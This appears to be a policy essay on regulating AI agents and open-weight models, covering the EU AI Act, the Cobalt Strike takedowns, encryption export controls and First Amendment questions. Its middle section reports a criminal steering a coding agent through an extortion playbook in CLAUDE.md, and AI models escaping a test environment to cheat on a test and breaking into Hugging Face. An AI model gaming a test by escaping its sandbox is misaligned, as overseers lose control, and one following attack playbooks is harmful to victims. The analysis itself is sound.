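The act defines the recall of an AI system but not of a model. Recalling a system means getting it returned to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. Returning a file achieves nothing, because the sender still has a copy. A developer can disable a hosted model such as Fable 5, but not weights that others have downloaded. Taking a downloaded model out of service would require everyone who runs it to stop, and the developer has no list of those users.

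However, the definition covers any measure "aiming to achieve" these results. If the Commission applied the same idea to models, a developer could probably comply by making a serious attempt. It could delete its official downloads, shut down its own hosted version, ask the main hosting companies to stop offering the model and warn the customers it knows about. That would slow new downloads and persuade careful businesses, though not criminals, to switch to another model.

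A person who reposts an unchanged copy of a model's weights has no obvious role under the act. Article 93 is addressed to providers, and the act's definition of a distributor covers only those who supply AI systems, not models. Authorities might be able to use EU rules on online platforms to have the file removed, but they would have to do so site by site.

The Commission may also struggle to enforce the act against a foreign developer. The act normally requires a provider outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it, but Article 54(6) exempts open-source models without systemic risk, so the Commission might have nobody in Europe to contact about them. The developer of a model with systemic risk must appoint a representative, but a fine may do little to deter a company with no European revenue.

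EU lawmakers seem to have recognised the problem. In the 2026 ban on AI systems that undress people in images, they expected providers to correct misuse only where reasonable, given the system's "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)".

It is more practical for regulators to act against products that contain the model. If the model behind the recruitment agent proved dangerous, the German authority could order the Munich company to replace it or withdraw the agent. That would protect job applicants from this product, and similar orders could cover its competitors. Such orders would recall the products, but the model's weights would remain public.

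### The Cyber Resilience Act

The AI Act does little about the insecure defaults that caused so much trouble with OpenClaw. The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on the security of software and connected devices, deals with them more directly. It requires manufacturers to ship products with secure default settings, check the third-party components they use, including free ones, and fix vulnerabilities during a support period. A company that sold its own version of OpenClaw in the EU would have to meet these requirements.

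The law is less strict about free software that nobody sells. It creates a category of "open-source software stewards", which are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. A steward must adopt and document a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with market surveillance authorities and report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, to the extent that it takes part in development. Authorities cannot fine a steward for breaking these rules.

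A steward has to be a legal person, so the volunteer in Lisbon isn't one, but the OpenClaw Foundation might well be one. If it is, it would have to handle flaws responsibly. The law would not directly require it to turn on the sandbox, because the rule on secure defaults applies to manufacturers.

As adopted, the Cyber Resilience Act set 11 September 2026 as the start date for its reporting duties and 11 December 2027 for most of its other provisions. Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements generally counts as meeting those of the AI Act too, so the Munich company may need to do the security work only once.

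### Do product rules fit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act fits agents badly because it regulates models and systems as fixed products. An agent's risks depend heavily on where it works, which tools it has and what its user allows it to do, all of which can change after the sale.

In one example, Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine business. After Anthropic improved the model and the oversight tools, the agent did much better in the company's offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A safety assessment based on the agent's behavior in Anthropic's offices would have been misleading about its behavior at the Journal.

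The recruitment agent could go wrong in the same way. The Munich company might test it thoroughly on applications, and then the supermarket might connect it to staff email and medical leave records. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that steps that are harmless on their own can be harmful in sequence. An agent may safely read a database or send an email, but reading confidential records and then emailing an outsider may be a leak. They want organisations to check each proposed action against everything the agent has already done. Their paper is conceptual and has no experiments, so how well this works in practice remains open.

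Classifying risk is similarly difficult. The act's strictest duties depend on what a provider intends its system to do, which is hard to determine for an agent that can do almost any office task. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%. Draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 would help by making a general-purpose system high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A vendor that advertised an agent for sorting job applications could not avoid the classification by forbidding that use in the small print.

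Many suppliers of an agent's tools also fall outside the act's main roles, so the Munich company has to rely on contracts to get information from them, and it has no contract with the volunteer. The act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system in a safe state, but stopping an agent doesn't recall the rejection letters it has already emailed.

Defenders of the act can reply that it regulates use as well as products. The supermarket must monitor the agent and suspend it if it endangers people's rights, and the supermarket knows which records it connected to the agent. Other laws still apply, including data protection, consumer protection and employment law. If the agent discriminates against women, a rejected candidate can sue the supermarket without proving which layer was at fault. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, also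 treat software as a product, though they cover injuries and damaged property rather than unfair hiring.

This reply is convincing for employers and other organisations that people can identify and sue, but it is weaker as a defence of the AI Act itself. Gardhouse and colleagues note that providers must design oversight measures but that deployers have no clear duty to carry them out. Individuals cannot sue under the act, and its deployer duties won't apply until December 2027, so for now claims against these organisations depend mainly on general law.

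Rules could instead focus on the developer, which avoids having to guess how each system will be used. California and New York have passed laws that place safety duties on large AI developers. But those laws would not have covered OpenClaw, which one programmer started as a hobby. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest looking more at the tools and permissions that surround an agent, and at existing contract, tort and financial law.

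These rules would do little to stop a fraudster who downloads the volunteer's framework. He is a deployer under the act, since fraud is not a personal, non-professional activity, but he won't follow the instructions or appoint an overseer.

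## Attack tools and attack playbooks: Cobalt Strike and AI coding agents

The EU's product rules do little to stop a criminal who downloads a free tool. Companies and police have tried a more direct approach with Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for testing network security that became popular with ransomware gangs. They could sue over pirated copies because the program has an owner, and they could find its users because it needs servers to work. A written attack playbook for an AI agent usually has no owner who could sue and needs no servers that could be traced, although a company that hosts the model may see the playbook in use.

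### How criminals came to rely on a testing tool

Organisations hire security testers to behave like intruders. Cobalt Strike, a testing tool that dates from 2012, covers the stage after a break-in, when testers check what an attacker already inside the network could reach and whether anyone would notice. A small program called Beacon runs on the machine under test, and a control server elsewhere on the internet sends it commands and collects the results.

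Cobalt Strike is also useful to real intruders. Fortra, the security company that bought it in 2020, vets its customers, but criminals got hold of older versions, altered ("cracked") them and passed them around. Britain's National Crime Agency noted that the legal product comes with free training guides and videos, so criminals who adopted it needed little skill or money.

Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) linked ransomware families that used cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. The attacks forced hospitals to cancel procedures and delay chemotherapy. Microsoft had also seen groups acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran use cracked copies.

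Fortra first used American copyright law to get the files removed from Telegram, Twitter and file-sharing sites. In TechTarget's *Pursuing strategic partnerships to tackle Cobalt Strike abuse*, Fortra's Bob Erdman recalls that after two Telegram channels were closed, three new Twitter feeds might start sharing the same files. Anthropic had the same problem with the leaked source code of Claude Code.

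### From the files to the servers

Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit suggested going after the control servers instead, through a civil lawsuit, which is much faster than a criminal case. Microsoft and Fortra argued that the criminals were infringing copyright because they had altered and abused both companies' code. Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organisations share threat information, joined the case to show the court that the criminals were harming hospitals and that this was more than a dispute about licences.

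On 31 March 2023, a federal court in New York issued an order allowing the three organisations to disrupt the criminals' infrastructure. They could do this even though they did not know who most of the criminals were.

In a typical takedown, one of the partners spots a Cobalt Strike server, and Fortra checks whether it belongs to a licensed customer. If it doesn't, an automated system repeatedly notifies the hosting company until the server goes offline. The intruder then loses contact with every Beacon that reported to that server. The order is American, but Erdman says most countries respect US copyright notices or have similar laws.

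The partners also seized more than 200 internet domains and "sinkholed" them, redirecting their traffic to a harmless server. Infected machines that tried to contact the criminals instead reached the investigators, who could learn from the traffic.

Police joined in on a larger scale with Operation Morpheus, which ran from 24 to 28 June 2024, according to Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* (2024). The National Crime Agency led it after more than two and a half years of preparation. The agencies and their private partners flagged 690 IP addresses at 129 internet service providers in 27 countries, and 593 of them (86%) were offline by the end of the week.

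### What fell by 80%

In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years. Erdman told TechTarget that the count covers the systems that Fortra and its partners can see running each day, and ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow* also describes it as a daily figure. The count therefore excludes unused cracked copies. Fortra's announcement gave no method or underlying numbers.

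Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks malicious servers and assisted with Morpheus, publishes its own counts every six months. The figures below start with its *Botnet Threat Update* (2024) and include Sliver, a free open-source tool that does a similar job to Cobalt Strike.

| Period | Cobalt Strike servers | Sliver servers | Control servers of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 5,628 | 800 | 15,226 |
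| January–June 2024 | 3,348 | 665 | 14,248 |
| July–December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 | 13,720 |
| January–June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 | 17,258 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 | 21,425 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 | 14,952 |

The number of Cobalt Strike servers fell by 41% in the first half of 2024, mostly before Morpheus. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2025) reported a 12% rise in the half-year after the operation, and the number rose by another 10% in the following half-year. When Fortra made its announcement, the latest available count was only 34% lower than a year earlier.

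Fortra's claim could still be true. Its comparison starts in early 2023, before the first figure in the table. Fortra also counts the servers visible on a given day, while Spamhaus adds up those it finds over six months.

Suppose criminals set up 100 new servers every week. If each one survives for five weeks, about 500 are running at any time. If hosting companies start removing each server after one week, the number running falls by 80%, to about 100, even though criminals are setting up as many as before. A similar effect probably explains part of Fortra's figure, because the company also reported that the average time from detecting a server to taking it down had dropped to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

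Shorter lifetimes help because intruders have less time to work and must keep rebuilding. But they don't support Fortra's further statement that the fall had drastically reduced the software's availability to criminals, since anyone who had a cracked copy in 2023 could still have it in 2025.

### Where the attackers went

By the first half of 2026, the Spamhaus count had also fallen, to 80% below its late-2023 level, and Sliver had taken over first place. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) leaves open whether takedowns, a change in attackers' tactics or both caused the drop.

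Between late 2023 and early 2026, the number of Cobalt Strike servers fell by about 4,500, while the number of Sliver servers rose by about 2,200. If every additional Sliver server replaced a Cobalt Strike server, which these counts can't show, Sliver alone made up for about half of the decline. The total number of control servers fell by only 2% over the same period, though that total includes servers for many kinds of malware unrelated to either tool.

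*2025 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (Penny, Igoe and colleagues, 2025) also found a shift, with fewer Cobalt Strike servers in 2024 and notably more for Sliver and Brute Ratel, a similar tool that criminals had also cracked. Erdman himself said that similar tools were becoming more common as Fortra acted against unauthorised use of Cobalt Strike, and that the remaining unauthorised servers had moved to a small set of countries and hosting companies that respond slowly to complaints or ignore them.

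The best evidence that attackers use Cobalt Strike less comes from break-ins, because server counts are weak evidence about victims. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) ranks Cobalt Strike's Beacon fourth among the malware that the company's investigators found in 2025, after five years in first place. But in Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), Cobalt Strike still accounted for more than half of the control servers that the company linked to security-testing tools in 2025, down from about two thirds in 2024. Part of that decline came from the company tracking more tools.

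The move to Sliver also weakens the legal strategy. Its open-source licence lets anyone run the program, so its developers can't complain that a criminal's copy is pirated. They also have no customer list, so nobody can quickly tell a security tester's server from a gang's. Police can still seize a server used for a crime, and Microsoft had filed civil lawsuits over other malware for years before the Cobalt Strike case. But investigators must now find other proof that each server is malicious.

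The campaign was probably still worth the effort, because it made a popular and well-documented tool less reliable for criminals while licensed testers could keep using it. But it took several companies years of daily work, which few owners of a misused product could or would pay for.

### A playbook for a coding agent

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported that a cybercriminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data and extort money from organisations in several countries. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the operation had affected at least 17 organisations over the previous month, including government, health care, emergency services and religious institutions. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

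According to Briefly's *Anthropic Disrupts AI-Powered Cyberattacks Automating Theft and Extortion Across Critical Sectors*, the attacker put the agent's playbook in a file called CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads for lasting guidance. Programmers normally use this file to explain how their project works. The attacker therefore needed only an ordinary account and some text for this part of the operation, not cracked software. Claude also made some tactical decisions and analysed victims' finances to help set the ransom demands.

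Anthropic closed the attacker's accounts, built a classifier to screen for this kind of activity and added a new detection method. By then, the attacker had hit at least 17 organisations (Tenable, 2025). Anthropic could stop the operation from growing, but it couldn't return the stolen data.

The second major case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. Csernatoni and Pawlak write that the model did in a few days what would have taken skilled people months. The attackers were a highly capable group with links to a state, so Csernatoni and Pawlak do not conclude that anyone can now run such a campaign. The percentage measures the amount of work, not its difficulty, so the remaining 10–20% may have included the decisions that most needed an expert.

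Google also reported that groups from China, Iran and North Korea had used its Gemini assistant to support their operations, and OpenAI described similar misuse. This matters for account bans because someone banned by one company can try another.

### Intrusions in 2026

In the first half of 2026, most attackers still used AI to do familiar things faster. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) found that they mainly added AI to existing malware and intrusion methods, and did not run fully autonomous attacks.

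The most autonomous case was the July break-in at Hugging Face, which had no criminal behind it. Uren reports that the OpenAI models responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, escaped their test environment to cheat on the test. OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The intrusion involved tens of thousands of automated actions.

OpenAI was running these models itself, so it had at least as much control over them as a provider has over a model a customer is using. It could have stopped them if it had recognised in time what they were doing.

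Arrests and account bans are also of little use in a case like this. The sensible remedies are a more secure test environment and a duty on the developer to maintain one. A regulator can enforce that duty because it knows who the developer is.

Mandiant investigators saw password-stealing malware that checked infected machines for AI tools and gave them prewritten prompts to help with its search. If such a tool uses a hosted model, the requests come from the victim's account. Closing that account would punish the victim and leave the attacker free to continue elsewhere. The provider can do better by blocking the requests and warning the victim.

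### What disappears without a host

A coding agent has to send its model the instructions and the result of each action, so when the model runs on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic may be able to see an attacker's playbook, the target and how far the attack has progressed. A company that rents out a server used to run Cobalt Strike normally sees much less.

Besides refusing requests and closing the account, the provider can use this information to look for the same behaviour in other accounts and alert the victims. The classifier is particularly useful because it also applies to future accounts, so it may flag a banned attacker who registers under a new name. It can also catch a reworded playbook, provided that it checks the agent's actions and not only known text.

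None of this removes the playbook from the attacker's computer. If he loads it into an agent that runs an open-weight model on his own hardware, no company receives the instructions or the results, so no provider warns the victim.

The public also learns less about attacks that use privately run models. The August and November cases became known because a company was monitoring its own service and chose to publish what it found. Known cases therefore mostly involve hosted models, and the small number of reported attacks with privately run models is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

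An attacker who makes this switch gets a model some months behind the best hosted ones. That lag would no longer protect anyone from the 2025 playbooks, because on short hacking tasks GLM-5.2 matched hosted models newer than any the attackers could have used in either 2025 case. A playbook written for one model may work less well with another, but its author can edit it.

| | Pirated Cobalt Strike | Playbook for an AI agent |
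|---|---|---|
| Who could claim copyright | Fortra and Microsoft | The author, who may be the attacker |
| How to recognise misuse | The server has no valid licence | Someone must judge what the agent is doing |
| What outsiders can detect | The control server | Requests to a hosted model, or only the attack itself if the model runs privately |
| Who can cut off the user | The hosting company | The model's provider, or no one |
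| Likely substitute | Sliver or a similar tool | The same text with another model |

A criminal who writes a playbook of this kind is not going to sue the people who copy it, so for practical purposes it has no owner. Governments could ban these playbooks, but a security tester's instructions to an agent may look almost identical to an attacker's, and a ban would be hard to enforce because the files are so small.

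Even the campaign against Cobalt Strike did not try to suppress knowledge. The training guides and videos stayed legal, and a criminal who had learned from them could apply much of that knowledge to Sliver. A playbook for an agent is more worrying than a training video because the user can apply it without learning the material first.

### What arrests and seized servers still achieve

Police can still target other parts of an attack run by an AI agent, even if the model runs on a home computer. A thief may need rented servers to control the operation or store stolen data, and an extortionist has to collect a ransom.

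Police have become better at seizing criminal infrastructure. In May 2025, the second round of Operation Endgame, an international campaign against malware that lets attackers deploy ransomware, took down 300 servers and 650 domains. It also seized €3.5 million in cryptocurrency and led to arrest warrants for 20 people. Two of the malware families it targeted, Latrodectus and DanaBot, dropped out of the 20 most common in Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2025) for the first half of the year.

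Those gains tend to be specific to the malware that police target. Latrodectus had itself expanded after the first round of Endgame in 2024, according to Recorded Future, and newer families such as CastleLoader appeared in 2025. After police disrupted LummaC2, a program for stealing passwords, a rival called Vidar filled part of the gap, and LummaC2 also proved resilient.

Some hosting companies don't cooperate. Stark Industries, one of the sanctioned hosts in Recorded Future's review, had 931 newly observed control servers in the first half of 2026, the second most of any network on Spamhaus' list. Other networks can still refuse traffic from such a company. Erdman argues that defence becomes easier when the remaining criminal servers are in a few known places.

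Arrests, unlike takedowns and bans, can stop a person from starting again with another tool. Uren describes recent successes against Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young hackers that the US Justice Department links to more than 100 intrusions and over $100 million in ransom payments. In July 2026, a British court sentenced two leading members, aged 18 and 20, to five and a half years each for their part in a 2024 breach of Transport for London. Another man had pleaded guilty to separate charges in April, and Finland had extradited a fourth suspect to the United States in June.

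These arrests may matter more than one would expect from their number. Several security firms thought that two to four people drove the group's activities by choosing targets and assembling teams. Removing a few organisers who are hard to replace can disrupt many attacks.

AI agents could make arrests more or less effective. If one person with an agent can attack 17 organisations in about a month, arresting that person prevents more harm than arresting one member of a large team. But if agents can supply much of the skill that the organisers used to recruit, someone else can also replace the arrested person more easily. There is too little evidence so far to tell which effect is larger.

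The slowness of law enforcement is a more certain problem. The Transport for London hackers were sentenced about two years after the breach, and Uren cites cybercrime expert Allison Nixon's view that the FBI has to wait until juvenile suspects turn 18 to arrest them. A provider that recognises an attack can close the attacker's account the same day. If the attack runs on a private model, the first chance to intervene may come when the target's security staff notice an intruder.

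## Encryption software and export licences in the 1990s

The companies that pursued Cobalt Strike acted after criminals had the program. The United States government tried to act earlier with encryption software, by requiring a licence to export strong products. The licence requirement kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for years, but did little to stop people who went looking for it. The lawsuits that followed are now central to the argument over whether a government may require a licence to publish AI models.

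### Why encryption counted as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War, almost all buyers of serious encryption equipment were governments or armies, and American export rules classed the equipment as munitions whatever its purpose. Intelligence agencies had a strong interest in keeping that classification because they relied on reading foreign messages.

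In the 1970s, IBM and several academics developed strong encryption for civilian use. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, recount that the government first tried and failed to gain legal control over research and publication. It then found that export rules gave it considerable control over what companies sold. Both authors worked for a computer company, Sun Microsystems, and clearly sympathise with the industry.

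An exporter of munitions needed a separate State Department licence for each sale that named the product and the customer. Approval could take weeks or months. A company that sold software through shops often couldn't apply, because it didn't know who the final buyers were.

For goods with both civilian and military uses, the Commerce Department considered whether a foreign buyer could get the same product elsewhere. The munitions law had no such test, so officials could refuse a licence even if the customer would buy from a foreign competitor instead.

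In 1992 RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, made a deal with the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Under the deal, products that used approved methods could get quick export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits.

### What one more bit does

A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. A brute-force attack, the crudest kind, tries every one. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion values, and Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could try them all in about a month.

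Each extra bit doubles the number of keys and therefore the length of the search. Sixteen extra bits multiply it by 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at the 1992 speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1 month |
| 41 bits | 2.2 trillion | 2 months |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | About 5,500 years |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | About 1.4 million years |
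| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 26 trillion trillion years |

On average, an attacker finds the key after trying half the possibilities. More computers speed up the search, but a thousand of them only offset about ten extra bits of key length. In 1998 a digital rights group built a machine for $250,000 that could break a 56-bit key, but it would have had no realistic chance against a 128-bit one. Longer keys took almost no extra computing time to use, so customers saw little reason to accept short ones.

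A 40-bit key was too weak to protect a company's product plans for long. The NSA also had reason to dislike 40-bit encryption, because its equipment had a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. If even a few percent of the world's traffic had used weak encryption, selecting them would have become much harder.

### PGP and the printed book

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer new to cryptography, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. PGP spread over the internet, and a federal grand jury in San Jose investigated Zimmermann for more than a year. The case closed in 1996 without charges.

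MIT Press had meanwhile published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface designed for scanners. Anyone abroad who bought the book could scan the pages and rebuild the program. The government didn't challenge this. Diffie and Landau suspect that the book helped end the investigation, but the grand jury gave no reasons.

The export rules of 1996 explicitly distinguished between encryption code on paper, which needed no licence, and the same code on a floppy disk, which did. The exclusion for published material exempted most other public software from export control, but not encryption software in electronic form.

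### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, partly to make a political point. The export rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, which turn any input into a short, fixed-length output. Snuffle showed how to turn a hash function into encryption. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages and couldn't encrypt anything until someone added the hash function.

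The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish the code, an academic paper about it and a set of instructions in English. He sued in 1995, arguing that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, meaning a rule that people must get official permission before speaking. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

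The government replied that source code differs from a recipe or a manual because it can make a computer do something without telling the user anything. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three Ninth Circuit appeal judges rejected this argument. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and that speech doesn't lose its protection just because it is also useful.

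The judges then examined the licensing procedure, which let officials refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. Officials had 90 days to decide, but could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant who lost couldn't go to court. The judges compared this with *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court decision that allows licensing of speech only with a short, fixed time limit and prompt review by a court. *Freedman* also requires the censor to go to court and prove its case, although judges disagree about whether that applies to every licensing scheme. The judges held the encryption rules unconstitutional because they lacked both a fixed time limit and prompt court review.

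The dissenting judge thought that most people who export encryption code want to use it, not discuss it, so exporting it is usually conduct rather than speech. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules violated Bernstein's own rights as an academic, but he would not have struck down the rules for everyone.

People still cite the majority's opinion, but it binds no court because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it on 30 September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place because the government changed the rules. Bernstein continued to object to the new rules, but in 2003 the trial judge found that he had no standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The withdrawn opinion also did not rule on compiled object code.

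Peter Junger's case produced a firmer but narrower ruling. Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed chapter of his textbook but said an electronic version would need a licence if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that courts should consider what the code does when deciding whether a restriction is justified, and that national security can sometimes outweigh free speech. It didn't decide whether national security did so in this case, and sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new export rules.

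The Sixth Circuit also said the government must show that the harm is real and that its rule will reduce it "in a direct and material way". That could be hard to show for a file that thousands of people already have.

### The relaxation of 2000

The US government relaxed its export rules in steps. In late 1996 it offered companies two years of easier exports for 56-bit encryption products if they promised to develop systems that let someone recover the keys. It dropped that condition in 1998, but by then customers wanted 128-bit encryption.

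The decisive change came on 14 January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export products with keys of any length to private customers in most of the world, usually after a single technical review. The bureau kept its restrictions on seven countries it classed as supporters of terrorism, and many sales to foreign governments still needed a licence.

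The bureau required no review of source code that was free and public. The publisher only had to send the bureau the code or its web address by the time of first release, and an email was enough. People who later used or passed on the code didn't have to report anything. Posting the code where anyone could download it also didn't count as knowingly exporting it to a banned country.

A programmer in California could therefore email the bureau a link and publish the code the same afternoon. The rule gave officials a record of the code but no power to delay its publication. In 2021 the government ended even this notification requirement for code that uses standard cryptography, as *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements* explains.

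### Why the government gave way

Foreign companies could supply strong encryption, and several European countries had looser rules than the United States, which made the American export controls less effective. Open-source software weakened the controls further, because programmers abroad could add encryption that an American project had left out to comply with the rules. But foreign availability had been growing for years without leading the US government to abandon the controls entirely.

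Commercial pressure probably determined when the government loosened its export controls. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and online shopping needed secure connections. In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed all five House committees responsible for it. Before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support, announced that the administration would change the rules itself. Acting without a new law also let officials keep powers that the law might have removed.

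Litigation probably mattered most for public source code. Gore made his announcement four months after Bernstein's victory on appeal, when the government still risked a Supreme Court ruling against licensing code. The new rules let the government ask the court to drop the case. The bureau, however, said it treated source code leniently because open-source development was growing.

The government also had other ways to get information. A 1994 law required phone companies to build wiretapping into their networks, and agencies could learn a lot from who contacted whom, even if they couldn't read the messages. These alternatives made loosening export controls easier to accept, though they don't explain why the government resisted until 1999. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, one senator called for new controls on encryption, but neither the administration nor the rest of Congress joined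 him.

### What the controls achieved

Diffie and Landau opposed the export policy but judge that it succeeded for forty of its fifty years. It worked because making two versions of a product was expensive, especially when the two had to communicate, so many companies also sold the weaker, exportable version at home. Anyone who cared about encryption could install PGP, but business users who didn't think about it got whatever came with their software.

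Weak encryption also outlasted the export rules that had required it. In 2015, fifteen years after the government relaxed those rules, researchers disclosed FREAK and Logjam, two flaws in the way browsers and websites set up secure connections. Many servers still accepted the short "export-grade" keys of the 1990s. An attacker who could intercept a connection could trick both sides into using one, then break it and read the traffic. Even people who had never bought an exported product were exposed.

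### Are agent code, playbooks and weights speech?

The source code of an agent framework has a fairly strong claim to First Amendment protection. Programmers read, discuss and change OpenClaw's code, and that kind of use persuaded the judges in *Junger*. The ruling binds federal trial courts in only four states, but judges elsewhere can follow it.

Playbooks may have an even stronger claim to First Amendment protection than code, because they are mostly ordinary prose. The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion placed Bernstein's English instructions closer to the core of the First Amendment than his code. A government lawyer could answer that an agent carries out a playbook directly, as a computer runs a program. The Ninth Circuit panel anticipated a similar argument in 1999, writing that computers' ability to respond to spoken commands shouldn't give officials unlimited power to censor speech in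 advance. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) raises a related First Amendment objection to regulating the documents in which developers set out a model's values.

Even so, free speech wouldn't excuse someone who gives a thief an attack playbook to help with a particular burglary. A general ban on publishing such texts is harder to defend because it would also cover security training.

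Model weights are harder to classify than source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions for machines, whereas people use source code to express ideas to each other. This seems right about the file itself, since nobody learns anything by reading trillions of numbers. Weights look more like object code, and the court in *Bernstein* did not decide whether the First Amendment protects object code.

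The opposing case rests on what a model's weights represent and produce. An article in Lawfare argues that language models are a form of "pure speech", so restrictions on them should face the strictest test courts apply. Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects both the public's right to receive a model's answers and a company's choices about training data and safeguards. But a hosted model could satisfy a right to receive answers, so that right doesn't necessarily extend to downloading the weights.

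The law is unsettled. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights, yet they classify limits on releasing open models as a prior restraint. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) concludes that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

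### Licensing weights as if they were speech

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that weights may not be speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. If courts later decide that weights are speech, a system with those protections is more likely to survive a legal challenge.

Such a scheme might follow *Freedman*. Congress could define the dangerous capabilities that justify a refusal, give officials perhaps 60 days to test a model, and require them to persuade a judge before blocking it any longer. The June 2026 order against Anthropic had none of these features, although it restricted access to hosted models rather than publication.

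These protections would be useful even if weights aren't speech. An official with no written criteria can punish a company for criticising the government, and a company that fears this may keep quiet. In the 1990s, software vendors told the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, that they had reason to hide their dissatisfaction with the export rules because they depended on the officials who administered them.

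Someone who shares Rozenshtein's view could reply that the government would be accepting burdensome limits that the constitution doesn't require. Proving that a model is dangerous might mean revealing secret intelligence or explaining an attack in open court. Deadlines are also riskier for model weights than for films, the subject of *Freedman*. If officials run out of time and the developer publishes, nobody can recall the model when a later test shows that it can break into hospital computer systems. A judge could reduce this risk by extending the delay while testing continues, but repeated extensions would recreate the indefinite wait that Bernstein faced.

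Some opponents of licensing would object that it is still censorship, even when decisions are fast and fair. If model weights are pure speech, good procedure alone wouldn't justify refusing a licence.

### How agents differ from encryption

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. It can hide a criminal's messages, but it doesn't break into anyone's computer. An AI agent can send fraudulent invoices or attack a network, and may harm people who never chose to use it. Governments therefore have a stronger reason to restrict a dangerous agent than they did to restrict PGP, provided the restriction works.

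People who use encryption also have a mathematical advantage, because a longer key adds far more work for an attacker than for the user. Network owners have no comparably easy way to stay ahead of attackers, even with agents to help find flaws.

PGP ran on ordinary personal computers, so the government had few ways left to control it once it had spread. Many users of the largest open-weight models, by contrast, still depend on rented hardware.

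Publishing a large model's weights as a printed book wouldn't work either. A typical playbook fits on two pages, but Kimi K3's weights would fill more than 900 million, even with one character for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters and 3,000 characters to a page.

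## Tornado Cash: sanctions on software that no one can switch off

In August 2022 the United States government banned Americans from using Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. The government's encryption rules had tried to control who could publish a program, whereas this ban covered the use of one already running. Tornado Cash's developers had deliberately given up the power to change or stop its core. Use fell by about 70% after the ban, but the program kept running, and an appeals court later ruled that the government had exceeded its powers. Prosecutors also charged three of the developers, which raised the question of when people should be held responsible for software that others misuse.

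### How the pools hide a payment

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain. It records every payment in its currency, ether, and anyone can read the amount and the addresses of the sender and recipient. An address is like an account number with no name attached. But a friend who repays someone for dinner learns that person's address and can look up every other payment to or from it.

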